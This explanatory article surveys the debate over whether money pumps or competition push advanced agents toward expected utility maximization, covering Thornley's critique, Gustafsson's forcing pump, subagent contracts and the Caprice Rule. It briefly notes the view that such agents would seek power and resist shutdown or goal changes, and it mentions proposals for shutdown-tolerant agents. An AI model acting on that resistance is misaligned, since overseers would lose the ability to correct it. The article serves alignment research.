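# Competition rather than money pumps as the pressure toward expected utility maximization

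## What was the money-pump argument, and where does Thornley say it fails?

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. An agent counts as an expected utility maximizer if an observer can represent its choices this way, even if the agent never does the calculation.

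Writers on AI safety have argued since about 2007 that advanced artificial agents will be expected utility maximizers, because any other agent is liable to lose things it values through its own choices. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, disputed this in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid every such loss. Some critics replied that these losses were never the main pressure toward expected utility maximization, and that training, design and competition may favour expected utility maximizers because they make gains that other agents miss. The dispute matters because many of the writers who expect advanced agents to be expected utility maximizers also infer that such agents will seek power and resources, and will resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

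### The coherence argument

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent worse off than if it had refused to trade. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a version from the 1950s. A job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean offers the full professorship, then charges $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to swap back to the full professorship. The candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

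The candidate has pursued a dominated strategy, meaning a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The coherence argument uses this idea to predict what advanced AI will be like. In Thornley's reconstruction it runs:

1. There are theorems showing that any agent who does not count as an expected utility maximizer will, in at least some situation, pursue a dominated strategy.
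2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be expected utility maximizers.

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility maximization from an agent's need to avoid vulnerabilities. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a large family of "coherence theorems", each linking the avoidance of some kind of self-defeating behavior to some kind of consistency. Thornley objects that no theorem in the family supports the first premise.

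### What the theorems prove

The best known of them is the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. An agent counts as an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X. Put another way, it strictly prefers X, strictly prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
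- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it still does so after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery Z.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

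The theorem connects the axioms with a way of describing the agent. It does not cover loss or exploitation, or what happens to an agent that violates an axiom. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are the same kind of result. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief.

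The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, because it does address domination. It states that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions based on observations, avoids strict domination by any other policy if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley explained in the comments why the proof needs Completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences has no single real-valued utility function, so its policy cannot be written as a vector of real numbers. Without that vector, there is no hyperplane separating the available policies from those that would dominate the agent's own, and the proof needs that hyperplane to derive the probabilities.

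Completeness therefore needs its own argument, and the natural candidate is a money pump. This argument matters because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for Transitivity and Independence, and his closely related argument for Continuity, all assume Completeness.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley argues that completeness is a substantive assumption, because an agent can lack a preference between X and Y without being indifferent between them. When it has to choose, such an agent may pick X one time and Y another, just as an indifferent agent might. A small improvement to one of the options tells the two cases apart.

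An agent with no preference between two options is indifferent if any improvement or worsening of one of them, however slight, would create a preference. For example, an agent indifferent between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, will prefer one pot if someone adds a dollar to it, and the other pot if someone removes a dollar from it instead. An agent has a preferential gap if its lack of preference survives a slight improvement or worsening of one option. For example, someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Preferences that contain at least one preferential gap are incomplete.

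The difference can show up in behaviour. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley described a test. An agent picks A over B and later trades A for B, so it has no strict preference between them. It is then offered A plus a dollar in exchange for B. An indifferent agent would accept, so an agent that refuses has a gap. The test assumes that the observer knows what kind of thing the agent has preferences about (goods, say, and not whole histories of trades), since otherwise any behaviour fits some utility function. Thornley points out that the coherence argument needs the same assumption to yield any predictions.

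### The single-souring money pump

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump against an agent with a preferential gap, which Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between A and B and between A− and B. It starts with A and knows every trade it will be offered.

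At node 1, the agent can keep A and make no further choices, or swap A for B. It may swap because it does not prefer A to B. At node 2, it can keep B or swap B for A−. It may swap again because it does not prefer B to A−. Making both trades is a dominated strategy, because the agent ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

Yet the agent's preferences never require it to end up there. It can keep A at node 1, or take B and keep it at node 2, without acting against its preferences. The pump works only if the agent happens to accept both trades. Gustafsson agrees that this makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up having only exchanged an album for an egg.

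Thornley generalizes the way out into a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. A later version is called the Caprice Rule. An agent following the policy may swap the egg for the album, but will then refuse the egg less a dollar, because it has already given up the full egg. Thornley claims the policy protects an agent from every possible money pump for Completeness and never makes the agent act against its preferences.

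The proof of the second claim assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades are coming, and that it can reason by backward induction, working out what it would do at later nodes before choosing at earlier ones. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It will move on only if at least one of B and C is not strictly worse than A. Suppose B is strictly worse than A, so that the policy requires C. If the agent strictly preferred B to C, then by transitivity it would also strictly prefer A to C. Both B and C would then be worse than A, and it would not have moved on. So C is not strictly worse than B, and the policy does not require the agent to choose anything it disprefers. The same reasoning extends to larger trees.

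Foresight about future trades is among the assumptions because without it, a loss need not reflect badly on the agent's preferences. An agent with complete preferences might end up with A− because of a bad forecast, if it passes up A expecting something better and then finds only A− and worse on offer. But foresight is a strong assumption to make about a machine acting in the world, and in the comments Thornley became less convinced that it is reasonable when the aim is to predict how advanced agents will behave. Thornley also allowed that without it, one money pump against intransitive preferences does seem to work.

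Another commenter found a case that led Thornley to amend the policy. An agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly. Someone then offers the agent X−, which is a little worse than X but better than what the agent now holds. The original policy seems foolish here because it forbids the trade. Thornley narrowed the policy to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the refusal, and attributed the remaining loss to bad luck.

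Yudkowsky, also in the comments, tried to construct the missing theorem. For Transitivity, he offered a cycle of trades like the dean's. For Completeness, he proposed swapping any two goods the agent could not compare, in whichever direction completed a pump, reasoning that an agent with no preference would not object. Adding the Complete Class Theorem was then supposed to give a coherence theorem. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy would object to the trade that completed the pump. The cycle of trades is also insufficient, because Transitivity requires more than ruling out cyclic preferences.

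### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson had already built a money pump designed to be inescapable. He starts from the single-souring case and argues that making both trades is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It cannot be the choice at node 2, because A is a sunk cost by then and A− is no worse than B. The mistake is therefore giving up A at node 1. Since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent does later, giving up A is a mistake even for an agent who would go on to keep the album. The resulting rule of precaution is that an agent should not give up X for a choice between X− and something it does not prefer to X−.

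He then applies the rule to an agent that starts with A and faces up to four offers. A−− is A− minus another dollar, and B− is a slightly worse version of B. The gaps in the agent's preferences between the egg and the album remain despite these small losses.

| Node | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with A− | goes to node 2 |
| 2 | ends with A−− | goes to node 3 |
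| 3 | ends with B | goes to node 4 |
| 4 | ends with B− | ends with A |

The agent reasons backward from the last offer. At node 4 it might choose either A or B−. Declining at node 3 therefore risks B− and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B, so precaution requires it to accept B. This means that at node 2 it is choosing between A−− and B, and might take either. Declining at node 1 therefore risks A−− and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A−, so precaution requires it to accept A−. The agent pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept by declining all four offers, and this time its preferences and the rule together required it to pay.

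The argument relies on a premise Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, but the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. It therefore needs a different version of the premise, that advanced agents' dispositions to choose never depend on options they have left behind. Thornley rejects this version. An agent that remembers what it has turned down, and acts on the memory, is a counterexample. Such an agent will not take B− at node 4 because it has refused B, and it will not take A−− at node 2 because it has refused A−. Declining at node 1 can then lead only to A or B, neither of which is worse than A−, so the agent no longer has a reason to pay.

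Gustafsson and Thornley debated the policy in the comments on the EA Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems*. Gustafsson said that the policy was not new, and that his book had already criticized it as the "Conservative Approach" to sticking with a plan. He argued that an agent at node 2 of the simple pump has no reason to refuse A−, because the lost chance of A should no longer concern it. He added, correctly, that wanting to avoid money pumps is not by itself a reason to adopt the policy, since having complete preferences would work just as well. Thornley was willing to grant that the agent has no reason to refuse A−, because he needed only the claim that advanced agents might refuse it anyway. That possibility is enough to show that incomplete preferences need not lead an agent to pursue dominated strategies, but it gives no reason to expect that the agents people actually build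 will follow the policy.

Much of the early discussion was about the title. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "straightforwardly wrong", arguing that the theorems are real and plainly bear on coherence. He also asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that the usage was standard and that the label did not matter, because the first premise of the coherence argument is false whatever the theorems are called.

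A more consequential question in the comments was who would run a money pump on a superintelligence, and what would push it to become coherent if nobody did. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, suggests that the process that makes an AI powerful may also remove self-defeating behaviour. One commenter on LessWrong went further, saying that anyone trying to construct, find or evolve the most powerful agent possible would probably end up with something very close to an expected utility maximizer. Thornley replied that this could well be right. The post had argued against a different claim, that a powerful agent which starts out with incomplete preferences will later complete them to escape domination. It had left open whether something other than exploitation favours complete preferences from the start.

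## How could competition or training favour expected utility maximizers without any exploitation?

A money pump takes something from an agent, but an agent can also do badly by passing up available gains, which requires no exploiter. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on Thornley's post that "Things are dominated when they forego free money", and not only when someone pumps money out of them. If agents with preferential gaps regularly miss gains that expected utility maximizers collect, any process that rewards collecting gains will favour the maximizers.

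Commenters pressed for an example. One considered an agent that cannot compare an apple with a banana. It can still trade its apple for a banana and $10,000, because a large sum may settle a comparison that a small one does not. If it turns down some smaller sum, it behaves like a dealer who buys at one price and sells at a higher one, and an expected utility maximizer that is unsure what things are worth may do the same. Yudkowsky was also asked, more directly, how an expected utility maximizer would beat an agent with gaps in its preferences if both were put in a sandbox universe and made more intelligent. A good answer has to identify a gain that the agent with gaps misses, and a process that makes such agents rarer because they miss it.

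### Self-correction, outside shaping and rivalry

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, listed three ways coherence arguments could affect a real system. An incoherent agent may have a reason to reform its own preferences. The designer or selection procedure that produces the agent may have a reason to make it more coherent. Coherent agents may also have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones. Grace discussed only self-reform in detail. She expected the other two to be similar but had not thought them through.

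The routes differ in the standard used to judge gains. An agent correcting itself uses its own preferences, while a designer shaping an agent uses the designer's. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it's Tuesday and it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be perfectly coherent, but the two of you together could have done better, so you have a reason to change it. In rivalry between agents, the standard is whatever helps an agent survive and gather resources, and an agent can satisfy its own preferences perfectly while being outcompeted.

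Training shapes a neural network from outside and does not require competition with other agents. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a single network's parameters in the direction that lowers its error score. Evolution combines shaping with competition, because organisms compete and the winners pass on their traits.

Writers on LessWrong use the name "selection theorems" for results that start from an environment or a training process and derive what kinds of agent it produces. Coherence theorems instead describe an ideal agent. A money pump can serve as a very simple selection theorem, because agents with cyclic preferences go broke where dishonest traders are common. Most of the work on incomplete preferences so far consists of informal arguments and toy models.

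Thornley conceded that a search for the most powerful agent may well end near an expected utility maximizer. That concession concerns agents shaped from outside, whereas his post had argued only against self-correction as a pressure in that direction. The commenter who prompted the concession then argued that, to avoid dominated strategies, an agent must either satisfy all the axioms or drop Completeness and compensate with knowledge of future trades, backward induction and a special policy. Thornley agreed. He also agreed that an agent with a single preferential gap differs only slightly from an expected utility maximizer, but pointed out that agents can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently.

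The strength of these pressures is unknown. Grace observed that they have not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since people still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Grace did not put much weight on this, because engineers have quickly gotten computers to do things that biological and cultural evolution took far longer to achieve.

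### Gains that a committee leaves behind

The search for a specific missed gain began with markets. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a system can be inexploitable without having a utility function. His example was an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom. Nobody can lead it around a cycle because it never trades one for the other. Wentworth modelled such a system as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. A market is similar, because nobody in it has to accept a trade that makes them worse off.

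A committee of this kind may not stay as it is. Grace compared two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying themselves. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's outing. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple have a reason to reach an agreement and drive off.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar case against Wentworth's model of markets and reconstructed their disagreement in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Both distinguished systems that nobody can drain of resources from systems that never pass up a guaranteed gain. Wentworth held that competition explains only why systems are hard to drain, since a system that others can drain will not control valuable resources for long. He saw no comparably strong reason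 for systems to stop passing up guaranteed gains. At this stage, competition was part of Wentworth's case against expecting utility maximizers.

To show that a group of agents need not behave like a single agent, Wentworth described two trades that a market of two people, Alice and Bob, would refuse. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Soares replied that in practice they would accept both, because people who want peppers will find a way to make such a deal. The two trades together would leave Alice up two peppers and Bob back where he started, so Alice could give Bob a pepper and each would end up with one more pepper than before.

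They may not even need a side payment. Suppose Alice and Bob know that the market will receive one of two offers, with equal probability: Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain almost $500,000, whereas neither gains anything if each keeps a veto.

Soares conceded that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth had pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start trading energy with each other. The argument therefore applies to agents that are clever enough to notice the gain and can make an agreement that secures it.

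### The pizza contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, retracted the central claim of *Why Subagents?* and credited Soares with the counterargument that changed Wentworth's mind. They had a practical reason to return to the subject, because Thornley had entered a prize competition with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to design agents that do not resist shutdown. That proposal would face a serious problem if incomplete preferences tend to become complete.

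Their example has John and David choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few offers, each to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. No utility function can represent this by treating "no preference" as equal utility, because mushroom and pepperoni would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, even though the pair prefer pepperoni.

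The vetoes can keep John and David from getting a pizza they both prefer. If John allows trades from mushroom to anchovy and David allows trades from anchovy to pepperoni, they can end up trading mushroom for pepperoni, which both want. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up a veto. Their joint preferences are now complete, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

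But giving up both vetoes outright may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize the contract. When it is signed, one random draw determines whether John gives up his veto, and another determines whether David does. They choose the probabilities so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same.

As an invented example, suppose the pair play 60 times, signing a fresh contract each time, and each run contains one disputed offer. In 40 runs they hold mushroom and John vetoes the trade to anchovy. In the other 20 they hold anchovy and David vetoes the trade to pepperoni. The table compares keeping both vetoes with giving up both, and with a contract that allows the mushroom-to-anchovy trade half the time and the anchovy-to-pepperoni trade always. It shows expected numbers of runs and each person's total utility over all 60.

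| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 160 |
| Randomized contract | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 120 |

Outright surrender gives David the whole gain. Under the randomized contract, 20 runs still end in anchovy and a net 20 move from mushroom to pepperoni, so both people gain on average. But no single run makes both better off. John does worse when mushroom becomes anchovy, and David does worse when anchovy becomes pepperoni. The contract therefore appeals to both only if they sign before they know which offer is coming.

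### From the contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell generalize the example with a distinction between strong and weak incompleteness. Preferences are strongly incomplete if there are three states A, B and C such that the system prefers B to A but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, as do the egg less a dollar, the egg and the album. An agent with the kind of preferential gap Thornley describes therefore has strongly incomplete preferences. Preferences are weakly incomplete if some comparisons are missing but no such trio exists.

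With strong incompleteness, a suitable contract always exists in the model. C becomes more common as the probability of allowing moves from A to C rises, and less common as the probability of allowing moves from C to B rises. If setting both probabilities to one makes C more common than it was originally, lowering the first probability can restore C's original frequency; if it makes C less common, lowering the second can. Some probability must work in each case because the frequency changes continuously. Either way, the contract shifts some probability from A to B.

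Without strong incompleteness, the system already has a utility function. We can construct it by grouping together states between which the system has no preference. If the system prefers a state in one group to a state in another, it must prefer every state in the first group to every state in the second, since any exception would create a forbidden trio. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and each state's utility can be its group's position in that ranking.

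From these results, Wentworth and Lorell argue that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because filling in a missing preference always lets the system do better by its own standards. Only a utility maximizer has no such improvement left to make, so they conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

The construction ranks a finite set of outcomes, but a ranking does not determine how an agent will choose between gambles, so *expected* utility maximization needs further argument. The post is meant as an intuitive sketch for others to make rigorous. It notes that bargaining between the subagents might break down, and that two people with different beliefs about the coming offers might not find any probabilities they both like, though bets or insurance might then help. Thornley's main objection is that the vetoes come from one particular decision rule, which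 an agent with incomplete preferences need not follow.

### Who does the optimizing?

The set-up also contains an oddity called "inconsistent myopia". John and David trade myopically, each comparing the new pizza with the current one and ignoring what he might later exchange it for. Yet they sign a contract purely for the sake of later trades.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two ways to resolve this. The first is to make John and David farsighted throughout, so that they value a mushroom pizza more if vegetarians are about to offer sausage for it. A pizza's value would then change as time ran out or news arrived, and the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed set of preferences. The second is to put the foresight outside the agent. A designer, evolution or gradient descent might optimize the preferences beforehand, and a myopic agent would then trade on them.

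If the foresight comes from outside the agent, the argument is about selection rather than self-correction, and it depends on different conditions. John and David sign because each gains by his own utilities, whereas gradient descent responds only to the training score. If pepperoni scores higher than mushroom, the vetoes lower the score and training will tend to remove them, but if every topping earns the same score, training puts no pressure on the vetoes. A score also ranks anchovy against the other toppings, so training would favour that ranking rather than a compromise between John and David.

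### Offers of sure gain

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors drafted a similar argument, centred on selection, before *Why Not Subagents?* appeared. Their example is Atticus, an agent made of two subagents with opposite preferences between A and B, each with a veto. Someone offers to swap Atticus's A for B plus a dollar, and later to swap B for A plus a dollar. Accepting both would leave Atticus with A and two extra dollars, but one subagent or the other vetoes each swap, so Atticus misses a sure gain without being exploited.

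They treat the vetoes as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Vetoing is defection, and mutual vetoing is the default outcome. The subagents can escape it if they expect to keep meeting such offers with no known end, can make binding commitments, are copies of each other, or can read each other's source code. This implies that an agent made of similar parts should be more coherent than one made of dissimilar parts.

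On this account, an environment that keeps offering sure gains selects for agents whose subagents strike deals, and the deals make the agents' preferences more complete. Once preferences are nearly complete, money pumps against violations of the other axioms begin to work, and selection can favour those axioms too. Exploitation thus returns after missed gains have pushed agents toward completeness, which Thornley showed money pumps could not do.

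Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors also describe an opposing pressure. An agent with limited computing power cannot check that all its preferences fit together, and each new preference might complete a cycle that someone could exploit. Leaving some comparisons open therefore protects it. Which pressure is stronger depends on how often the environment offers free gains and how often it contains traders looking for cycles.

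Readers raised two objections. The first was that a committee with vetoes is only one model of incomplete preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences for some other reason might accept both of Atticus's swaps. A committee can represent its preferences, but that does not show that it would behave like one. The second objection was that some gaps are worth keeping. A parent may have had no preference between the children they might have had, but would not replace their actual children with others for half a cent. The reader who gave this example accepted that selection pressure might be real, but thought it should be resisted.

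### A theorem without traders

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) make the argument without trades or adversaries in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Their setting is a deterministic Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. A policy picks the action at each step, and only the final state has value.

Some policies are optimal only if every final state is assigned the same value. Suppose every state is reachable from every other at each step, and a policy always stays where it is. If the policy is optimal, X must be at least as good as Y, because the policy stays in X when it could move to Y, and Y must be at least as good as X for the same reason. This holds for every pair of states, so they must all be equally good.

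The general proof works backward from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state reachable from it. If an optimal policy chooses X over Y in one situation and Y over X in another at the same time step, X and Y must have equal value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. The policies that are optimal only when all final states have equal value are exactly those for which chains of these equalities link all the final states.

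The stay-put policy is much like the pizza agent of *Why Subagents?*, which never traded in either direction. But the toy theorem assigns a single number to each final state, so it assumes complete values from the start, much as the Complete Class Theorem assumes complete preferences. Suppose the final states are the egg, the album and the egg less a dollar. An agent sometimes takes the album over either version of the egg and sometimes does the reverse, but it always takes the egg over the egg less a dollar. The theorem implies that no non-trivial values make this behaviour optimal, but that doesn't show that the agent has done badly by its own incomplete preferences.

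The model also leaves out uncertainty. According to the paper, the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, and a stronger theorem would ideally derive the agent's probabilities as well as its values. The paper predicts that other features will carry over to richer settings, including the focus on effects far from the agent's current decision and the fact that no adversaries are needed. The result depends on that focus, because if every step could earn its own reward, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards.

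In the comments, the LessWrong user keith_wynroe accepted the theorem but questioned what people infer from it. Utility maximizers seem dangerous because they maximize resources, but a system can have preferences about future states without maximizing any particular resource in them. Wentworth replied that the theorem does not require a notion of resources. He still thought it easy to argue that future systems will use the resources people care about efficiently, because people will train them to, but he had come to prefer a different argument. A utility function that fits an arbitrary system usually concerns details close to the system itself, whereas a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave, at least approximately, as if it were maximizing a utility function over things far away.

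Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, noted that the theorem is empty if the process always starts in the same state and only one path leads to each end state, because an observer can then explain any path as the best way to reach wherever it went. He thought this matters little in practice because the real world offers many routes to the same outcome. He suggested starting from the claim that systems with preferences about the distant future are dangerous, and then asking whether people are likely to build them.

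## Does an agent with incomplete preferences really do worse?

In the pizza example, John and David missed the pepperoni because each of them vetoed any swap he ranked as a loss. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed this veto rather than the gap in the pair's preferences. He called it the "myopic veto rule" and said Wentworth and Lorell had considered no other. Thornley agreed that this rule leads to dominated strategies, and had already said so in *There are no coherence theorems*. But an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a different rule.

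### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's alternative compares whole sequences of trades. It represents the agent by a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers Y to X if Y ranks at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. The Caprice Rule has two parts:

1. Do not make a sequence of trades that ends in X if another available sequence ends in something you prefer to X.
2. Choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

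The Caprice Rule includes Thornley's original policy of never settling for something worse than an option already turned down. It also forbids settling for something worse than an option the agent will be able to get later. The rule takes its name from a similar one by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions.

That second prohibition deals with the single-sweetening money pump, which has the same structure as the pizza example. The agent starts with A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A+, a slightly better version of A. It prefers A+ to A, but has a preferential gap between B and A, and between B and A+. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is anchovy and A+ is pepperoni.

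An agent with the veto refuses the first swap and keeps A, although it could have had A+. An agent following the Caprice Rule sees that it can end with A, B or A+, and rules out A because A+ is better. It therefore makes the first swap, then either keeps B or swaps it for A+. The pizza contract worked by moving probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Here the agent never ends with mushroom, so a contract would have no probability to move.

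Thornley denies that this makes the agent a utility maximizer. When it isn't facing a money pump, the agent may swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then decline to swap A for B+, a slightly better version of B. A utility maximizer that made the first two swaps would have to be indifferent between A and B, so it would take B+.

The rule requires the agent to make a plan and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson sees no reason for the agent to keep to the plan, but Thornley answers that the plan only breaks ties for an agent with preferential gaps. An agent with cyclic preferences that escapes a money pump by keeping to a plan must at some point choose against a strict preference.

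### Who notices the missed gain?

The Caprice Rule helps only if the agent knows that the first swap leads to the second. A myopic agent might keep A and never learn that it could have had A+. Thornley compared this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. He doubted that it counts as a dominated strategy, and argued that even if it does, the agent would not change its preferences, because it is unaware of the loss. Money pumps for Completeness therefore face a dilemma, because an agent that foresees the trades can follow the Caprice Rule, and one that does not foresee them has no reason to change its preferences.

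Wentworth and Lorell had suggested that the foresight might belong to a designer or a training process. Thornley called this "a cool result in its own right" but said it does not vindicate the traditional coherence argument, in which agents themselves recognize that maximizing expected utility is the only way to avoid dominated strategies.

This matters little for predicting what kind of agent training will produce, because training can respond to a loss that the agent never notices. One commenter pointed out that cyclic preferences raise the same issue. A myopic agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay to keep trading around the cycle forever, and be satisfied with every trade. If we expect advanced agents not to behave like this, it is because something outside them has penalized the losses. Setting outside pressure aside therefore weakens the case for Transitivity too.

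But an outside optimizer can give the agent foresight instead of filling the gaps in its preferences. An agent with foresight can follow the Caprice Rule and keep those gaps. The same commenter found it odd to imagine a process that removes dominated strategies but leaves the agent myopic. Human designers can also choose to preserve the gaps, as Thornley hopes they will, to build agents that do not resist shutdown.

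### When filling the gap does not help

Thornley also questioned whether filling a gap would reduce a myopic agent's losses. Suppose a designer has to decide in advance how the agent will choose between A and B. The designer expects the agent to meet one of two money pumps, each with probability 0.5. In the A+ pump, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, so the agent pursues a dominated strategy if it chooses A. In the B+ pump, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, so it pursues one if it chooses B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of pursuing a dominated strategy is

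0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever the value of p. The table shows how often the agent ends with each outcome if it accepts every improved option it is offered.

| Choice between A and B | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with even odds | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Always choosing B replaces A with A+, but it also replaces B+ with B.

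If the A+ pump has probability 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, an agent that chooses A with probability p has a 0.4 + 0.2p chance of following a dominated strategy. Always choosing B lowers this only to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule. Even the reduction to 0.4 is not clearly an improvement by the agent's own preferences, because the agent gives up B+ to get A+. A training score that puts A+ and B+ on one scale could still favour always choosing B.

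Reducing the number of dominated strategies can also be the wrong goal. In Thornley's example, an agent with complete preferences can take A or A−, which is A minus $100 (the amounts here are invented). If it takes A−, it is then offered A plus $1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise gets no further offer. Always taking A− results in a dominated strategy 40% of the time, against 60% for always taking A. But always taking A− leaves the agent $39.40 worse off on average, so always taking A is much better. Thornley took all this to suggest that *Why Not Subagents?* is more about the value of commitments for agents that will later be myopic than about incomplete preferences.

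### Trades that may never come

Wentworth replied that the main problem with the Caprice Rule is that the agent has to know which trades will be available, and it may not know this even if it plans ahead. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they do not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth also noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples the agent was only indifferent between keeping the gaps in its preferences and filling them. He suspected that this indifference arises because small decision trees implicitly give many trades zero probability.

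Thornley extended the rule by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the agent has A and thinks that if it swaps A for B, it will have a 50% chance of getting to swap B for A+, which it would do. It is then choosing between A and a gamble with equal chances of A+ and B. If the agent prefers one of these options, it chooses that one. If it has no preference, Thornley says neither choice is dominated.

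The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen objected that keeping A is still a mistake. An agent that takes the gamble gets A+ half the time and B the other half, and it does not prefer A to B. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that is choosing a career and cares about love and money. It gives love a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, gives money the rest, and prefers one career to another only if it scores higher at both ends of that range. Accountancy (A) scores 0 for love and 10 for money, a slightly better-paid accountancy job (A+) scores 0 and 11, and music (B) scores 10 and 0.

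| Option | Score if love has weight 0.4 | Score if love has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| A+ | 6.60 | 4.40 |
| B | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 10% chance of A+, 90% chance of B | 4.26 | 5.84 |

The gamble scores lower than A at one end of the range and higher at the other, so the agent has no preference between the gamble and A. Yet it does not prefer A to either A+ or B.

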